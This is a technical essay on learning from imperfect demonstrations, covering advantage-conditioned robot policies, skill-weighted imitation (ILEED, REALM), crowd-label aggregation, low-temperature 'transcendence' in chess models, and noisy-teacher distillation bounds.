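Training a model on mixed behaviour and then asking it for good behaviour predates π0.7. In 2021, Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and colleagues introduced the Decision Transformer, which predicts each action from the recent past and the return, the total reward still to come in that episode. After training, the user asks for a high return. The returns used in training are calculated from recorded rewards, so nobody has to judge how well each episode went.

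A return is a crude label for a single action, because it also depends on everything that happens afterwards. A good grasp gets a low return if the operator later drops the shirt. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) gives an example from espresso making: a robot that picks up the portafilter (the handled basket that holds the coffee) at a bad angle will later struggle to insert it in the machine. The offline reinforcement learning algorithms that did badly on robomimic faced the same difficulty of judging actions by later results.

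π∗0.6, released in November 2025, uses a more precise label, the advantage of each action over what the model expected. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, begin with a reward of −1 for every time step, so that slow work costs more, and a large penalty if the episode ends in failure. A separate network then learns to predict the value $V$ of each situation, meaning the total reward the robot can expect from there on. For an episode that will succeed, this is simply minus the number of steps left. The advantage of the action at step $t$ is

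$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t),$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$, and $N$ is 50 steps, or one second, when the model trains on a particular task.

Suppose the network predicts that the task will take another 1,000 steps, so that $V(o_t) = -1000$. If it predicts only 900 more steps one second (50 steps) later, the advantage is $-50 - 900 + 1000 = +50$, because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50. If the shirt slips and the prediction rises to 1,200 instead, the advantage is −250. The real system rescales these values. A clumsy episode can therefore contain many actions with a positive advantage.

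The program compares each advantage with a threshold and adds the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the model's input. In general training, the threshold is set so that about 30% of the demonstration data counts as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where good demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy, Amin and colleagues set it so that only about 10% did. At run time, the user adds "Advantage: positive" to the input.

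Bayes' rule shows what that request does. If $I$ stands for the positive label, then

$$\pi(a \mid s, I) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{p(I \mid a, s)}{p(I \mid s)}.$$

The policy starts from the ordinary clone and raises the probability of each action that was labeled positive more often than average. Amin and colleagues draw on a theoretical result that such a policy performs at least as well as the mixture of people and earlier models that produced the data. The guarantee assumes correct advantages, but the value network only estimates them.

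### Learning from the robot's own failures

Physical Intelligence points out that a robot that copied its own attempts without labels would learn to repeat its mistakes. Advantage labels make those attempts usable. Amin and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of a task, then let it practise while people judged which attempts had succeeded. On most tasks, an expert operator also took over in some episodes to correct errors. The researchers then retrained the model on all the data collected so far.

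| Task | Attempts without help | Episodes with corrections | Change from the model before practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 600 | None | Throughput up 50% |
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Espresso | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Box assembly | 1,200 | 720 | Throughput doubled |

Folding T-shirts and shorts provides the clearest evidence about learning from unaided attempts, because nobody corrected the robot during that task. The success rate passed 90% after the first 300 attempts, and the next 300 mainly made the robot faster.

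In another test, aimed at one specific fault, Amin and colleagues laid out an orange T-shirt in a position from which the earlier policy often folded it wrongly. They counted a fold as successful only if the collar ended up centred and facing upwards. After two rounds of practice, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning alone, without human corrections, but their appendix lists 658 episodes with corrections collected for this experiment, alongside about 1,000 without. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from the robot learning from its own failures.

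Amin and colleagues also compared labelling with weighting. Advantage-weighted regression keeps the usual cloning objective but multiplies each example's term by a weight that grows with the example's advantage. A model trained this way on the same T-shirt and shorts data reached a reasonable success rate but worked much more slowly than the labelled model. They attribute this to the weights, which come close to discarding much of the data. Some of the gap may also come from the models' different starting points, since only the labelled model's earlier, general training included advantage labels.

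The practice episodes later became training data for π0.7, this time with labels for speed, quality and mistakes. This single general model matched the separate π∗0.6 models on the tasks they had specialised in, and had higher throughput on varied laundry and box building. Because of the practice episodes, π0.7's training data included some very good robot behaviour as well as poor demonstrations. The eight laundry models are better evidence about learning from unskilled people, because their graded data came from human operators.

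### Whoever grades must recognise a bad episode

With quality labels, the graders need the competence that the demonstrators would otherwise need. In the example of the 100 writers, 60 of whom give the same wrong answer, a perfect clone asked for a correct answer will always give one if the graders can tell which answers are wrong. But if the graders share the writers' mistake, they will give the wrong answer top marks, and the clone will produce it whenever someone asks for quality. Graders can easily see a crooked fold, but they can't spot a wrong drug dose unless they know the right one.

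Even a good grader can't spot some faults when a demonstration is recorded. In CUPID's TuckBox task, for example, sliding the bin became a mistake only later.

π∗0.6 also takes some people's competence on trust. Its training program labels every human correction as positive, which Amin and colleagues call reasonable if experts always correct the robot well. They also admit that even experts can't guarantee consistent corrections. During fine-tuning on a task's demonstrations, all of those count as positive too. Elsewhere the threshold is relative, so about 30% of the demonstration data for a task will earn the positive label even if every operator was poor. Asking for a positive advantage then yields the better part of what those operators did, which may still not be good.

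Grading also takes labour. Amin and colleagues list their reliance on human labelling among the system's limitations. Another T-shirt-folding project, described in *Unfolding Robotics*, ran eight robot set-ups in parallel, and collecting data was still its longest phase. The team also found "good" much harder to define than it sounds.

Speed is the only one of π0.7's three labels that doesn't need a human scorer, since a program can count the steps. It might account for much of the labels' benefit, since the length of a demonstration was a good guide to the operator's skill on robomimic. Ai and colleagues removed all three labels together, so their results don't show how much the human scores added. Physical Intelligence also ran these tests on its own model, and the eight-model comparison covers only T-shirts and shorts, where fast work and good work often go together. The human scores would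 presumably matter more on a task where careless operators finish fastest.

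## Estimating each demonstrator's skill, in robots and in language models

Quality labels need a grader who can tell good work from bad. A program can sometimes do without such a grader if it knows who recorded each demonstration. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) presents ILEED, a method that learns a policy and an estimate of each demonstrator's skill at the same time. ILEED is a form of weighting that doesn't require anyone to supply the weights. Two of its inventors have since helped apply the same equation to language models that learn from crowdworkers.

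### A mixture of skill and guesswork

ILEED assumes that there is one ideal policy, and that each demonstrator follows it some of the time and otherwise picks an action at random. If $K$ actions are available, demonstrator $i$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability

$$p_i(a \mid s) = \beta_i\,\pi_\theta(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\beta_i}{K},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the program's current estimate of the ideal policy and $\beta_i$ is the demonstrator's skill. A demonstrator with a skill of 1 always follows the ideal policy, and one with a skill of 0 might as well roll a die. Training adjusts the policy and all the skills together to maximise the sum of $\log p_i(a \mid s)$ over the recorded actions. With every skill fixed at 1, this is ordinary behaviour cloning.

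A robot arm's movements are continuous, so the policy predicts a mixture of bell curves over possible movements. ILEED divides the variance of each curve by the demonstrator's skill, so lower skill means wider scatter around the ideal movement.

### Why inconsistent demonstrators lose influence

Let $p$ be the probability that the current policy gives to a recorded action. Differentiating the log-probability shows how strongly that action pulls on the policy's parameters:

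$$\nabla_\theta \log p_i = w\,\nabla_\theta \log p, \qquad w = \frac{\beta_i\,p}{\beta_i\,p + (1-\beta_i)/K}.$$

Here $w$ is the probability, computed with Bayes' rule, that the demonstrator was following the ideal policy rather than guessing. In behaviour cloning, $w$ is always 1.

Suppose there are four possible actions and the policy gives the recorded one a probability of 0.9. That action gets a weight of 0.97 if the demonstrator's skill is 0.9, and 0.29 if the skill is 0.1. If the policy instead gives the action a probability of 0.02, the weights fall to 0.42 and 0.01. So an unlikely action can still change the policy if the demonstrator is skilled, but it has almost no effect if the demonstrator is weak.

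The skill estimates follow from the other derivative:

$$\frac{\partial \log p_i}{\partial \beta_i} = \frac{p - 1/K}{\beta_i\,p + (1-\beta_i)/K}.$$

An action raises the demonstrator's estimated skill if the policy predicts the action better than chance, and lowers it otherwise. Early in training, the policy is roughly an average of all the demonstrators. Random actions can't be predicted from the situation, so the policy first learns mostly from the consistent demonstrators. Their estimated skill rises, which gives their actions more weight and moves the policy further towards them.

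The estimate measures how closely a demonstrator agrees with the shared policy, and no step in this loop compares an action with the right one. Agreement is a good measure of competence only if poor demonstrators make mistakes more or less at random.

The data also don't fully determine how confident the policy should be. Suppose the ideal policy takes the best of three actions 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, and all the demonstrators follow it perfectly. A policy that always takes the best action, combined with a skill of 0.7 for everyone, fits their recordings equally well. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the ideal policy is among the best fits, but ruling out other best fits requires further conditions on how different situations draw on the same abilities.

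### Skill that varies by situation

Someone may wash dishes well and vacuum badly. To allow for this, ILEED describes each situation by a list of numbers $f(s)$, which say how much it calls on each of several hidden abilities. A matching list $\omega_i$ describes how good the demonstrator is at each. The skill is then

$$\beta_i(s) = \sigma\big(f(s)\cdot\omega_i\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

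Beliaev and colleagues give an example with two demonstrators and three possible actions. In one situation, which requires a single ability, the ideal policy takes the best action 80% of the time. One demonstrator has mastered that ability and does the same. The other has a value of −1.79 for it, which gives a skill of 0.143, so this demonstrator takes the best action in $0.143 \times 0.8 + 0.857/3 = 40\%$ of cases. A policy cloned from both averages them and takes the best action 60% of the time. ILEED can recover the 80%, because a model with one skilled and one unskilled demonstrator fits the recordings better than a model with two identical ones.

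They tested this on three small grid puzzles in sequence: unlocking a door, crossing a strip of lava through a gap, and walking to a goal. Each of three simulated demonstrators was an expert at one puzzle and acted almost entirely at random in the other two. ILEED earned an average reward of 0.70, against 0.44 for the best demonstrator and 0.10 for cloning. A version that assigned each demonstrator a single fixed skill level earned only 0.19. In the other experiments, letting skill vary by situation did not help, and the researchers left it out.

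When all three demonstrators were experts at everything, ILEED scored 0.89 and the best demonstrator scored 0.94. Plain cloning scored 0.88 on the same data, so estimating skill probably did not cause the gap.

### Grid puzzles, a robot arm and chess endgames

In a grid task called Obstacles, an agent has to reach a goal without collisions. Beliaev and colleagues recorded ten simulated demonstrators. One followed a well-trained policy 99% of the time, and the other nine followed it only 1% of the time. ILEED scored 0.91, close to the trained policy's 0.95, while cloning scored 0.18.

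The demonstrators' incompetence can't explain that whole gap, because even when all ten were competent, cloning scored only 0.63 and ILEED scored 0.94. With one competent demonstrator in ten, the two methods tied on the lava task, but on the door task ILEED scored 0.57 and cloning 0.15. The tests also favored ILEED, because the researchers generated the poor demonstrators' mistakes with the same formula that the method assumes.

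In a harder test with human operators, robomimic's Square task, ILEED averaged a 66.4% success rate over seven combinations of operators, compared with 61.6% for cloning with memory. The gains were largest, at 7 to 8 points, when the data came from two operators with the same skill label, and were about 4 points when they came from two pairs of operators. With all six operators, where skill varies most, both methods reached 78.0%. One would expect the opposite pattern if ILEED worked by telling good operators from bad ones. The sets that gained most were also the smallest, so perhaps the looser objective just helps when data are scarce. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the cloning results come from the original robomimic study.

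Beliaev and colleagues used king-and-pawn endgames from about 10 million online chess games. They sorted the players into five groups by rating, treated each group as one demonstrator, and gave the program neither the ratings nor the rules. Its skill estimates, from the weakest group to the strongest, were 0.9207, 0.9274, 0.9298, 0.9328 and 0.9329. These rank the groups correctly, though the top two are practically tied. This suggests that weaker human players are a little less predictable, at least in these endgames. The learned policy played badly, losing the equivalent of 3.27 pawns per move by a chess engine's evaluation, but the plain clone lost 4.00.

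### Poor demonstrators who are consistent

A demonstrator can also reliably follow a bad plan. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, distinguish low precision (noisy choices) from low accuracy (a distorted view of what is worth doing). They simulated three demonstrators in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. ILEED achieved 1.06 times the best demonstrator's score when the demonstrators were only noisy, but about 0.85 times when each had its own distorted view, whether or not they were also noisy. A newer method that also estimates each demonstrator's bias achieved between 1.14 and 1.34 times the best demonstrator's score in the same tests.

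Those three biases differed from one another, whereas *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied poor behaviour that every demonstrator shares. Six simulated demonstrators controlled a four-legged robot, and their recordings mixed actions from a fully trained policy with actions from an early, poor version of it. The share of good actions ranged from 10% to 90% depending on the demonstrator, and half of all the examples were good. The trained policy scores about 6,770 and the early version about 1,270. Cloning reached 1,342 and ILEED 1,428. ILEED treats random-looking actions as a sign of low skill, so it is unlikely to mark down bad behaviour that is predictable.

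Pan and colleagues' own method, LEOS-IL, scored 6,085. It first learns to predict which demonstrator an action came from, and uses the differences between demonstrators to divide the actions into two groups. It can mistake the good group for the bad one, so an expert has to check a few actions. The main tests used five checks, but one worked about as well. ILEED needs no such check because it assumes that bad actions are random. LEOS-IL also lets the learner practise in the simulator, which ILEED doesn't, but practice alone does not explain its higher score, because an older method that also uses practice scored 1,387 on the same mixture.

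### The same equation for crowd labels

A crowdworker who labels a comment as toxic is also a demonstrator, with a fixed list of labels as the possible actions. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, therefore fine-tune language models with the same mixture. For a prompt $Q$ to which annotator $i$ gave the label $y$, one of $K$ options, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\omega) = -\sum_{(Q,i,y)} \log\left[\sigma(\omega_i)\,P_\theta(y \mid Q) + \frac{1-\sigma(\omega_i)}{K}\right].$$

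Here $P_\theta$ is the language model's prediction, and $\sigma(\omega_i)$ corresponds to the skill $\beta_i$. The prompt lists the options by letter, and the loss uses only the probabilities of those letters. After training, the user discards the skill estimates and keeps the model.

The usual alternative is to combine several people's labels before training. Majority vote takes the most common label for each item. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010) point out in *Learning From Crowds* that if one expert and several novices label an item, and the novices make the same mistake, majority vote picks the wrong label.

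*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for combining labels, designed for patient records whose true entries were unknown. For each true label, the method estimates how often each annotator assigns each of the other labels instead. It alternates between inferring the likely true labels from the current error rates and recomputing the error rates from those labels.

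Raykar and colleagues had radiologists' readings of medical scans in mind, and added a classifier that learns in the same loop. With two labels, their formula weights each annotator's vote by the log-odds that the annotator is right. A vote from someone who is right half the time has no influence, and a vote from someone who is right 10% of the time counts as evidence for the opposite label. REALM never reverses a vote this way, because the lowest skill it allows is random guessing. Raykar and colleagues assume that annotators err independently, but admit that this isn't true in general.

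Ghiasvand and colleagues compared the approaches on four datasets of real crowd labels. WikiAttack and WikiToxicity contain Wikipedia discussion comments, and SentPolarity contains sentences from film reviews. GoEmotions, the control, contains Reddit comments labelled by 82 trained raters of similar quality. The table gives test accuracy for a model with 250 million parameters.

| Dataset | Labels per item | Ordinary fine-tuning | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | REALM |
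|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | One | 84.7% | – | – | 92.4% |
| WikiAttack | All | 84.6% | 84.9% | 91.6% | 93.5% |
| WikiToxicity | One | 63.7% | – | – | 67.8% |
| WikiToxicity | All | 70.8% | 66.6% | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| SentPolarity | One | 84.2% | – | – | 87.0% |
| SentPolarity | All | 88.2% | 86.7% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| GoEmotions | One | 62.1% | – | – | 62.5% |
| GoEmotions | All | 61.3% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 61.5% |

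Across the three datasets whose annotators varied in skill, with a larger model included, REALM beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 points. Its average lead was 4.2 points with one label per item, where the only alternative was ordinary fine-tuning because there were no labels to combine, and 1.6 points with all the labels available. On GoEmotions, the difference never exceeded 0.4 points in either direction, as expected when annotators differ little in skill.

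The researchers also built the training pools only from the workers who agreed most and least with the reference labels, so the gain would presumably be smaller with an ordinary crowd.

Majority vote did worse than not combining the labels on two of the datasets. Dawid–Skene was usually stronger, but it can fail badly when most annotators are poor. One simulation used OpenBookQA, a set of four-option science questions, with three annotators who each labelled every question and were right 90%, 10% and 10% of the time. A model trained on the Dawid–Skene labels scored 19.4%, which is below chance, while REALM scored 56.6%. With annotators at 90%, 50% and 10%, Dawid–Skene led at first, 59.8% to 57.9%, but REALM led 61.8% to 59.8% after ten times as much training. Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that the Dawid–Skene labels don't change during training, so the model eventually memorises their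 remaining errors.

### Two poor annotators and one good one

Most of the simulations give each question a single label instead. In the hardest setting, the three annotators are again right 90%, 10% and 10% of the time, and each labels a third of the questions. The share of correct labels is $(0.9+0.1+0.1)/3 = 36.7\%$.

The table shows the share a single wrong answer gets on four-option questions, and the accuracy of a 780-million-parameter model on OpenBookQA. The same model scored 71.6% when it trained on the true answers.

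| How the annotators err | Right answer's share of labels | Largest share for a wrong answer | Ordinary fine-tuning | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 36.7% | 21.1% | 61.4% | 69.7% |
| Mostly towards the next option in the list | 36.7% | 36–42% | 57.8% | 69.0% |
| Each towards a different fixed option | 36.7% | 30.0% | 61.9% | 69.6% |
| The two poor annotators always towards the same option | 36.7% | About 60% | No test | No test |

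(The range in the second row arises because the study describes the size of the bias in two ways that don't quite agree.)

Ghiasvand and colleagues call the errors in the third row "systematic" and treat them as the most severe test. Each annotator's mistakes are perfectly predictable. For a clone, though, the errors count as scattered, because the two poor annotators never agree on a wrong answer, so the right answer is still the most common label.

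REALM's skill estimates in these tests were close to the values we would expect. If the model predicted every right answer with certainty, an annotator who is right 90% of the time with four options would have a skill of $(0.9-0.25)/0.75 = 0.87$, because some correct labels would be lucky guesses. One who is right half the time would have a skill of 0.33. On OpenBookQA with random errors, REALM's estimates were between 0.81 and 0.84 for the reliable annotators and 0.33 for the middling one. When one good annotator worked alongside nine poor ones, so that only 18% of labels were correct, a 250-million-parameter model scored 53.2% with REALM and 20.9% with ordinary fine-tuning.

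The shared errors in the last row are a different problem, because there the wrong answer has the lower loss. Assuming that the good annotator is skilled and the other two are guessing gives an average log-probability of about −1.07 per label. Assuming instead that the two poor annotators are skilled and the good one is guessing gives about −0.68, a clearly better fit. The policy learned under the second assumption puts a probability of 0.90 on the shared mistake, compared with 0.61 for a plain clone. So weighting by estimated skill could make the model more confident in an error that most annotators share.

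PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks with two options each, comes closest to testing this. Because each question has only one wrong option, everyone who gets it wrong gives the same answer. In the hardest setting, 63.3% of the labels are wrong. After ordinary fine-tuning, the larger model scored 26.3%, which means it had learned to choose the wrong answer. With REALM it scored 76.5%, almost as good as the 77.8% it reached with true labels.

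That is surprising, because the arithmetic again favours the wrong answers. The model probably leaned towards the right answers before fine-tuning. The good annotator would have agreed with it from the start, so the skill estimates could settle before the bad labels changed the model. Other results fit this explanation. When the skill estimates adapted more slowly, the 250-million-parameter model's score on PIQA fell from about 66% to about 40%. With nine poor annotators instead of two, it fell to 43.6%.

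If this is right, REALM can withstand shared errors when the model is already more accurate on the subject than the annotators are. The simulated mistakes depend only on an option's position in the list, so their content would not lead a model away from an answer it had already learned. A common human misconception may be harder to withstand, because it probably appears many times in the model's training data.

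The "systematic" rule fails with fewer than four options, because it counts along the list and can wrap round to the right answer. In the hardest setting on PIQA and on the three-option PubMedQA, it makes one of the two poor annotators always right. REALM beat ordinary fine-tuning in 152 of 162 simulated settings, and this flaw helps to explain why seven of its ten losses came on PubMedQA under the systematic rule.

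### Answers without a list of options

REALM works only when the possible answers form a fixed list, and the largest model tested had 780 million parameters, far fewer than current chat models. Ghiasvand and colleagues acknowledge both limits and note that the random-guess term has no direct equivalent for free-form text.

Modeling an unskilled writer as someone who picks random words would not help much. A writer who knows nothing about medicine still produces grammatical sentences, and a language model predicts most of those words far better than chance. The rule that updates the skill estimates would therefore rate nearly every fluent writer as highly skilled, including one who gets the drug dose wrong. To distinguish competent writers from merely fluent ones, the equation would need a description of plausible wrong answers in place of the random guess.

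## Beating weak chess players, and learning from a noisy teacher

ILEED and REALM need to know who produced each example. A model can sometimes outperform poor demonstrators without that information, just by always choosing its most likely action. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed this with chess. The paper uses "transcendence" to mean that a model trained to imitate a group scores higher than every member of the group.

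The researchers started with about a billion games from the website Lichess and made three training sets, limited to players rated below 1000, 1300 and 1500. They trained a transformer with 50 million parameters on each set to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The training data included the moves and results, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

To get a rating, each finished model played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish, set to three strengths rated about 1550, 1840 and 2140. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five tries lost the game. When the models almost always chose their most likely move, the one trained on players below 1000 reached a rating of about 1450 to 1500 (the study gives both figures), and the one trained on players below 1300 reached about 1500. The third, trained on players below 1500, did not exceed that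 cap. The first two also stopped exceeding their caps when the models sampled moves in proportion to the probabilities they had learned.

### Temperature as a vote

Temperature is the setting that controls how strongly sampling favours likely actions. If a model gives action $a$ the probability $p(a)$, sampling at temperature $\tau$ picks it with probability

$$p_\tau(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/\tau}}.$$

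A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are. Lower temperatures widen the gaps between them, and near zero the model always picks its most likely action. (The proofs in *Transcendence* use a slightly different formula with the same limit.)

Suppose two players contribute equally to the training games, and in some position each finds the best move 45% of the time. The rest of the time, one plays a move that loses a knight and the other plays a move that loses a rook. A perfect clone assigns the best move a probability of 45% and each blunder 27.5%. If both players make the same blunder, the clone assigns it 55%. The table shows how often the clone plays the best move in each case.

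| Temperature | Players blunder differently | Players make the same blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 12% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% |

A clone of either player alone would blunder at low temperature, because each player blunders more often than not. A clone of both gets the move right because the two players tend to make different blunders. In effect, each player divides one vote among the possible moves, and the clone picks the move with the most votes. Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, although the winning move can have less than half the votes, as it does here.

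They also prove that low temperature is necessary in their setting. Suppose $k$ demonstrators answer the same questions equally often, and let $R(f_i)$ be the average score of demonstrator $i$. A perfect clone $\hat f$ that samples at temperature 1 scores

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i),$$

because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. A sufficiently low temperature beats the best demonstrator exactly when the winner of the vote does. That holds for a single demonstrator who knows the right answer but sometimes picks at random. It also holds for a group of specialists who are each perfect in one area and guess in all the others.

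### Why the effect fails at 1500

Zhang and colleagues studied where the improvement came from, using 100 games that the model with the lowest cap played against the weakest Stockfish. For each position, they compared the model's move at low temperature with moves it might have made at higher temperatures. They used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each move.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top five |
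|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The gain averaged about two percentage points per move, but it was uneven, with some positions improving by more than five points. That fits how weak players often lose, playing reasonably well until they blunder at a key moment. If different players blunder in different ways, the vote removes the blunder.

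The researchers attribute the failure at 1500 to a lack of diversity. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. To test this, they measured the entropy of the players' moves in common positions. Entropy is zero when everyone plays the same move and highest when players spread evenly over all the legal ones. It fell as the rating cap rose, which agrees with ILEED's finding that weaker players are slightly less predictable.

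This evidence is fairly thin. There are only three caps, and entropy also counts disagreement between two good moves as diversity. The measurement needs positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. Another possible explanation is that 1500 may be near the limit for a network of this size that never sees the board, since the two successful models learned from different players but ended up with about the same rating. Training a larger model with the same cap would help separate the two explanations.

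Zhang and colleagues also found that several language models answered reading-comprehension questions better at low temperature. This shows that temperature matters for text, but the test didn't compare the models with the people who wrote their training data, so it doesn't show that the models outperformed them. The researchers stress that the effect comes from removing errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

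### When writers know different things

In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on facts. They built a large network of facts about fictional people and places, so that a pretrained model couldn't have learned them already. They simulated writers who each held some true beliefs and some false ones. In a false belief, one entity was replaced with another of the same type, such as one country with another.

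In the first experiment, 100 writers each knew a random 20% of the facts. About 20 writers therefore knew any given fact, and the others' errors were scattered, so the correct answer was usually the most common one. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, learned from their paragraphs and then completed over 80% of the facts correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. When it sampled its answers at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the writers' 20%.

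Because real non-experts often share their misconceptions, Abreu and colleagues propose a second route, which they call skill selection, in which people write mostly about what they know. For two writers $a$ and $b$, they prove that a clone sampling at temperature 1 can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big] > 0,$$

where $r_x(f_a)$ is writer $a$'s expected score on question $x$, and $g(a\mid x)$ is the share of the training examples on that question that $a$ wrote. In other words, the better-informed writer must tend to be the one who writes more.

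Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each always right in their own field and always wrong in the other's. On an even mix of questions, each scores 50%. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field, a perfect clone sampling at temperature 1 scores 90% in both. The earlier proof ruled this out only because it assumed everyone answers every question equally often.

Skill selection can in principle overcome a shared error, but experts may have to write far more per person than non-experts. If 10 lawyers know a point of law and 90 other people share the same misconception about it, each lawyer has to write more than nine times as much on the point as each of the others before the right answer wins the vote. Annotators who must answer every question they receive can't create that imbalance by staying silent.

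In the test of this idea, each simulated writer knew 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in particular subjects. With enough writers, the model became nearly perfect, and it did better when they kept more closely to their subjects. Even the writers who strayed most were five times as likely to state a given fact from a subject they knew completely as one from a subject they knew nothing about. The false beliefs appear to have been random again. The experiment supports the value of specialists, but it doesn't test whether they can outweigh a misconception that everyone else shares.

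Questions that no single writer could answer were harder. They required the model to link two facts known to different specialists. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model answered 34% of them correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on word statistics. Accuracy passed 60% when the model first wrote out the intermediate fact.

### One slip can spoil the rest

Voting needs enough examples of each situation. In a long task, a demonstrator's early errors can keep the recordings from ever reaching the later situations. Sriraman and colleagues prove how costly this can be when noise replaces the teacher's action with probability $\eta$ at each step:

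$$\pi^*_\eta(a\mid s) = (1-\eta)\,\pi^*(a\mid s) + \eta\,\nu(a\mid s),$$

where $\pi^*$ is the clean teacher's policy and $\nu$ is the distribution of the noise. The noisy action really happens, so it affects everything that follows. The student has to match the clean teacher after seeing only the noisy one.

Suppose the student has $n$ recordings of $H$ steps each and a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies that includes $\pi^*$. Suppose too that each candidate always takes the same action in a given situation, and that the student knows $\eta$ and $\nu$. A version of behaviour cloning that accounts for the noise then finds a policy $\hat\pi$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

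$$D(\hat\pi,\pi^*) \lesssim (1+\eta)\,(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The squared Hellinger distance $D$ is 0 when two policies produce the same trajectories with the same probabilities and 1 when they have no trajectory in common. The symbol $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor".

To keep this bound at the same level, $n$ must grow in proportion to $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$. With 20% noise and 31 steps, the factor is $0.8^{-33}$, or about 1,600. With 100 steps it is about 7.7 billion. With 1% noise and 31 steps, it is only 1.4. The factor becomes large once the expected number of slips per recording, $\eta H$, is well above one.

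A better method of learning from the recordings would not avoid this. Sriraman and colleagues prove that on some tasks, any method limited to recordings needs a number of them that grows roughly as $(1-\eta)^{-(H+1)}$, even when given an exact description of the noise.

Their example is a chain of situations in which the right action leads to the next situation and any other action leads to a dead end. Two candidate teachers differ only in the action they choose at the last step. If noise causes a dead end 20% of the time at each step, a recording of a 31-step chain reaches the last step with probability $0.8^{30}$, or about once in 808 attempts. The other recordings give no evidence about which teacher is the right one. Low temperature doesn't help, because hardly any recordings include a choice at the last step.

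The problem largely disappears if the student can act for itself and ask the teacher what to do in the situations it reaches. In the chain, a student that has learned the first 30 steps can walk to the last one every time and ask there. The teacher's answer is still noisy, but asking a few times is enough to identify the right action.

In general, the number of rounds the student needs then grows at most with the square of the number of steps:

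$$n \gtrsim \frac{H^2\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2(1-\eta)^2},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest distance from the clean teacher that the student will accept. For a teacher who always has one right action in mind, and noise that is scattered enough, the requirement doesn't grow with $H$ at all. It rises by a factor of $1/(1-\eta(1+\rho))^2$, where $\rho$ is the most probability that the noise can put on any one action. With 20% noise spread evenly over seven actions, that is about 1.7, whereas the bound for recordings of 31 steps rises by a factor of about 1,600.

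The method behind this second result also uses a vote, but among candidate policies instead of people. The student starts by giving every candidate the same weight, and takes the action with the most total weight behind it. Each time the teacher's advice matches a candidate's choice, the student increases that candidate's weight by a fixed factor. Noise in the advice sometimes increases the weight of wrong candidates, but the right one's weight increases more often.

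### On-policy distillation

Language-model developers already use a practical relative of this method, on-policy distillation. In ordinary distillation, a teacher model writes answers and the student learns to imitate them, which is SFT with a machine as the demonstrator. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer. At every token, the teacher then evaluates how the text should continue from what the student has written so far. The student's parameters change to reduce

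$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi^*_\eta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big),$$

where $x$ is the question, $y_{<t}$ is the student's text before token $t$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Another version reverses the order of the two policies inside the divergence. In practice, the teacher then proposes a next token at each point and the student learns to predict it.

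Sriraman and colleagues compared SFT with both versions, and with a variant of each that they call NAIL. The standard versions sample the student's text at temperature 1, while the NAIL variants generate it greedily, always taking the student's most likely token.

The first task was to add 31 digits modulo 7, writing down the running total at each step. For the digits 5, 4 and 6, the totals are 5, 2 and 1. The clean teacher was practically perfect. In the noisy condition, a random digit from 0 to 6 replaced the teacher's total at each step with probability 0.2. After the first wrong total, all later totals were random. Only about one recording in 340 contained no error.

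SFT learned fastest with the clean teacher but learned nothing with the noisy one. Neither version of standard on-policy distillation learned anything with the noisy teacher either, even after more than a million examples, while both NAIL variants reached perfect accuracy. Asking the teacher about the student's own work was not enough in this test, because how the student produced that work also mattered.

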